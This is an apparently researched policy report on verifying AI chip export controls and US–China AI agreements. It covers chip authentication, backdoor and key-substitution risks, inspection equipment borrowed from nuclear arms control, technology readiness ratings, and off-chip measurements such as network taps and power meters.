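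Certification would be easier to satisfy but weaker as evidence. It makes most sense for an American cloud company that runs its own data center abroad and can see its chips every day. A server maker loses that control once it sells its machines.

Inspection would avoid most of Nvidia's security objections but not all of SIA's. In 2012, SIA also opposed the military's DNA marks, which contained no electronics, citing cost and doubts about the technology. Customers might find auditors in the building more intrusive than a timed signal. Someone would also have to pay the auditors. The ten employees in CBO's estimate would write regulations, process licenses and prepare reports, while the inspection program that CNAS proposed would need 33 staff of its own. Exporters could pay for private auditors instead, but they would be less independent.

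## Authentication between rival states

An auditor working under the Chip Security Act would mostly check chips that American companies designed, using keys that those companies certified. An auditor verifying an agreement between rival states could not rely on this arrangement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks and would have physical access to its own chips. They want verification to make violations vastly more expensive for such a state, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

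### Keys from a rival's factory

Every attestation depends on a root key that belongs to the chip's maker. An American export officer can rely on Nvidia's key, but an American inspector in a Chinese data center might have to rely on Huawei's. A government that could direct the maker could have a powerful chip's key put into a much weaker chip. It could then show inspectors the weak chip, whose signatures would all be valid, and run the powerful one somewhere else. A Chinese inspector checking Nvidia GPUs in Texas would have the same worry.

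Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list other problems that arise when the inspector distrusts the chip's designer in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. The designer normally holds the keys for signing firmware updates, publishes the reference values for attestation and states the chip's speed. They suggest revoking the designer's signing keys, having both sides produce the reference values together, and comparing the chip's speed with that of known devices.

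None of this shows that the chip's circuitry matches the maker's disclosed design. To check that, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors take a random sample of chips, strip off the layers one by one, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the scans with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by examining a different layer in each of several copies, or by scanning only the part that holds the key.

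A small sample could be enough to find the threat that Ansari considers most serious, a backdoor built into a whole production run, because every chip in the sample would contain it. A scan can confirm that a chip matches the disclosed design, but someone would still have to confirm that the design has no backdoor. The maker would also have to reveal valuable trade secrets, and scanning would destroy each chip.

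Employees may be a better source of evidence here than microscopic inspection of chips. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because such changes need several layers of approval and leave a paper trail.

### The inspector's reading and the host's secrets

The inspector also needs equipment to read the chips, and the host has reason to fear that equipment. Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a talk given in Beijing, said that the inspector wants a true result from a relevant measurement, while the host wants no sensitive information to leak.

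American arms-control specialists use "authentication" for the inspector's process of gaining confidence in the equipment and "certification" for the host's. PNNL, a US government laboratory, noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses "authentication" for checking that data are valid. Below, "authentication" still means checking the chip.

The two sides' needs conflict because each wants to be the last to handle the equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the rules under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. An inspecting side that supplied its own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with the inspector present, and the host stored it between uses. The examination protected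 the host's secrets but gave the host a chance to tamper.

Checking a chip's identity should be easier than measuring a warhead. A radiation measurement can reveal how the warhead is built, so the equipment has to hide most of what it detects. The random number and signed reply in an identity check don't need to be secret. Both sides can record the exchange and check the signature on their own computers, so they don't have to trust the result the reading device reports.

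The host would worry mainly about the connection, because a reader plugged into a working server could introduce malicious software or copy part of an AI model. The host could reduce this risk by moving the chip to a test bench with no model on it and letting out only a reply of the agreed length. If the chip came from the inspector's country, the host might still suspect that its firmware was hiding data in the reply.

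Even the list of chips is sensitive, since an adversary could use data center addresses to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

### How ready the technology is

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of verification measures for feasibility and estimated how long each would take to design and introduce. The table compares their ratings with those in Ansari's survey.

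| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and locations | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High, under 1 year | Physical inspection is deployable now |
| Chip identity that a state can't fake | High, 1–3 years | Attestation that resists states needs research and development |
| Tamper-evident chips | High, 1–5 years | Not rated separately |
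| Tamper-proof chips | Medium, 1–5 years | FlexHEG, the closest design, needs research and development |

The disagreement about chip identity is smaller than it looks. Scher and Thiergart use "high" when they know of no major technological hurdle, even if much of the engineering remains. They call basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust" and suggest a private key or a physical unclonable function instead. Many AI chips already have some version of these. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state, and think that better-protected chips would take at least two more years.

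Ansari gives a similar reason, that Nvidia did not design the H100's security features to withstand physical attack, and adds that physical unclonable functions need more research before a registry could rely on them. Another estimate in the survey is that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop suitable on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

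Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-proofing lower than tamper evidence because a tamper-proof chip has to destroy its own capabilities when someone breaks in. A "medium" rating means that a technology needs some innovation, which they think fewer than 200 experts could achieve in a year. A tamper-evident chip doesn't have to disable itself, but it deters a state only if someone acts on what inspectors find.

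Scher and Thiergart's estimates all assume a worldwide political effort like the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. No such effort has begun in the two years since, so the estimates are better read as time needed after a decision to act than as calendar dates. Ansari's grades are one author's judgment of published work, and secret projects may be further along.

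Inspectors can count chips and read identifiers without new technology, but a rival state would call for a more demanding inspection, which would include destructive tests of hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Ansari cites researchers who consider that level of auditing "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about security features inside AI chips. They note that a graduate student with a laptop defeated Intel's version of the Trusted Platform Module in 2020, despite its high security certification. Chip designers rarely invite leading outside researchers to attack their products, and some flaws cannot be fixed after a chip is made. If such a flaw required replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, the cost would be $120 billion.

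They therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses the chips' own security features, two use network taps and sensors outside the chips, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Hard-to-copy chip identities would help inspectors follow a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. If a state faked the identities, it would still have to get past the other layers. Baker and colleagues think that the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

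### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

Authentication shows that a monitored chip in the rack is the declared one and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show what the chip is computing, so Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power to the whole facility.

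Authentication is central for new chips. An inspector who reads the same identity at the factory, the packaging plant and the data center has evidence that nobody swapped the chip along the way. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory where inspectors couldn't track the chips. They consider this practical because few companies are involved.

Inspectors cannot authenticate a hidden chip until someone finds it. Comparing factory records with declarations could show which chips are missing from the declarations, but not where they are.

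Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to be the first to become impossible as smaller amounts of computing become dangerous. A facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. One with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s uses the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and the equivalent of 100 fits in a 12-meter container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found all of those above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

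Koopmanschap and Barten say that even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a state actively hid them. One proposal they review would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size is about 600 times smaller than the facilities that satellites can reliably find.

Success with new chips would limit the problem, because the hidden stock could then include only chips made before the agreement. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that countries succeed at the first two tasks and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's work. Their confidence about known and new chips therefore depends on solving mutual trust.

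### Equipment both sides could accept

Arms-control researchers have developed a procedure that avoids the dispute over who handles the equipment last. The two sides design the reader together, and the host examines several finished copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the visit and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The remaining copies stay under a joint seal as spares. The inspector can't bring in an altered reader, because the host has examined every copy, and the host doesn't know which copy the inspector will use.

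Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and dismantles one. A cheating host needs the first to be altered and the second to be clean. The host's best choice is to alter five, which gives a chance of success of

5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28 percent.

If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host does best by altering two, and the chance falls to about 13 percent. This assumes that dismantling a reader always reveals an alteration, which is doubtful for modern electronics. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) write in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* that processors are probably the most complex components in such equipment. That complexity makes them harder to check. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), inspectors cannot yet physically examine modern digital circuits completely.

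One response is to use much simpler electronics. For *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser built an inspection device around the 6502, an old processor with about 4,200 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The 6502's designers never imagined this use, so they are unlikely to have planted a backdoor for it. A chip reader would need to be slightly more capable than a 6502 to check signatures quickly. Ansari describes a proposed signature-checking circuit with about 40,000 transistors, although protection against physical attack would probably require more.

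The 2026 warhead paper uses analog circuits instead of digital processing. The circuits distinguished a fake made of depleted uranium from highly enriched uranium, but changing the measurement means physically changing the circuit. An analog device could compare a GPU's power draw with a reference, but it would be a poor choice for checking digital signatures.

*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes a sensor whose security is built into its material, so it doesn't depend on trusted electronics or secret keys. The nearest equivalent for AI hardware is a seal with a random pattern, but inspectors would still need a camera that both sides trusted.

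Open designs are another way to build trust, and Petrie and colleagues hope rival states could treat their open-source flexHEG almost as a neutral third party. But a published design doesn't prove what a factory built. Baker and colleagues add that even a genuine open-source security component could be a decoy, present on the chip but not controlling anything. They suggest publishing only some details of a verification system, because openness may also help a cheater find weaknesses.

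Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system for confirming that a warhead was genuine. Reading chip identities is simpler than authenticating a warhead, which is a reason for some optimism, but both share the problem of finding hidden switches in complex hardware.

Baker and colleagues think a host would trust a third-party inspector more readily than a rival, but a new international body would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

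### Measurements outside the chip

Inspectors could also rely less on the chip by recording the data that goes in and out of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors capture, hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center. If asked later, the host would have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. Unexplained traffic could indicate undeclared computing.

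This works only if the inspector knows about every connection, so it would still require physical inspections and cameras. Storing the data would also be difficult. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a single server might capture about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inspectors would have to process the data immediately or keep only random samples. Taps on individual AI chips would capture more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced components to accommodate the taps.

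Power meters are simpler but less precise. A small amount of forbidden work could go undetected because it falls within the measurement error, and this problem grows as dangerous AI systems need less computing. Accurate monitoring might take one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. The host would need to check that the sensors weren't being used to spy, and the inspector would need to check that the host hadn't altered them.

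An inspector can use outside measurements to test whether a chip's claimed identity is plausible, but not to determine which individual chip is in a rack. Measuring power would reveal a dummy server, because it draws none. A weak chip with a powerful chip's key could sign a challenge correctly, but it would take too long to finish a large calculation that the inspector chose and timed, unless it could pass the work to a faster machine elsewhere.
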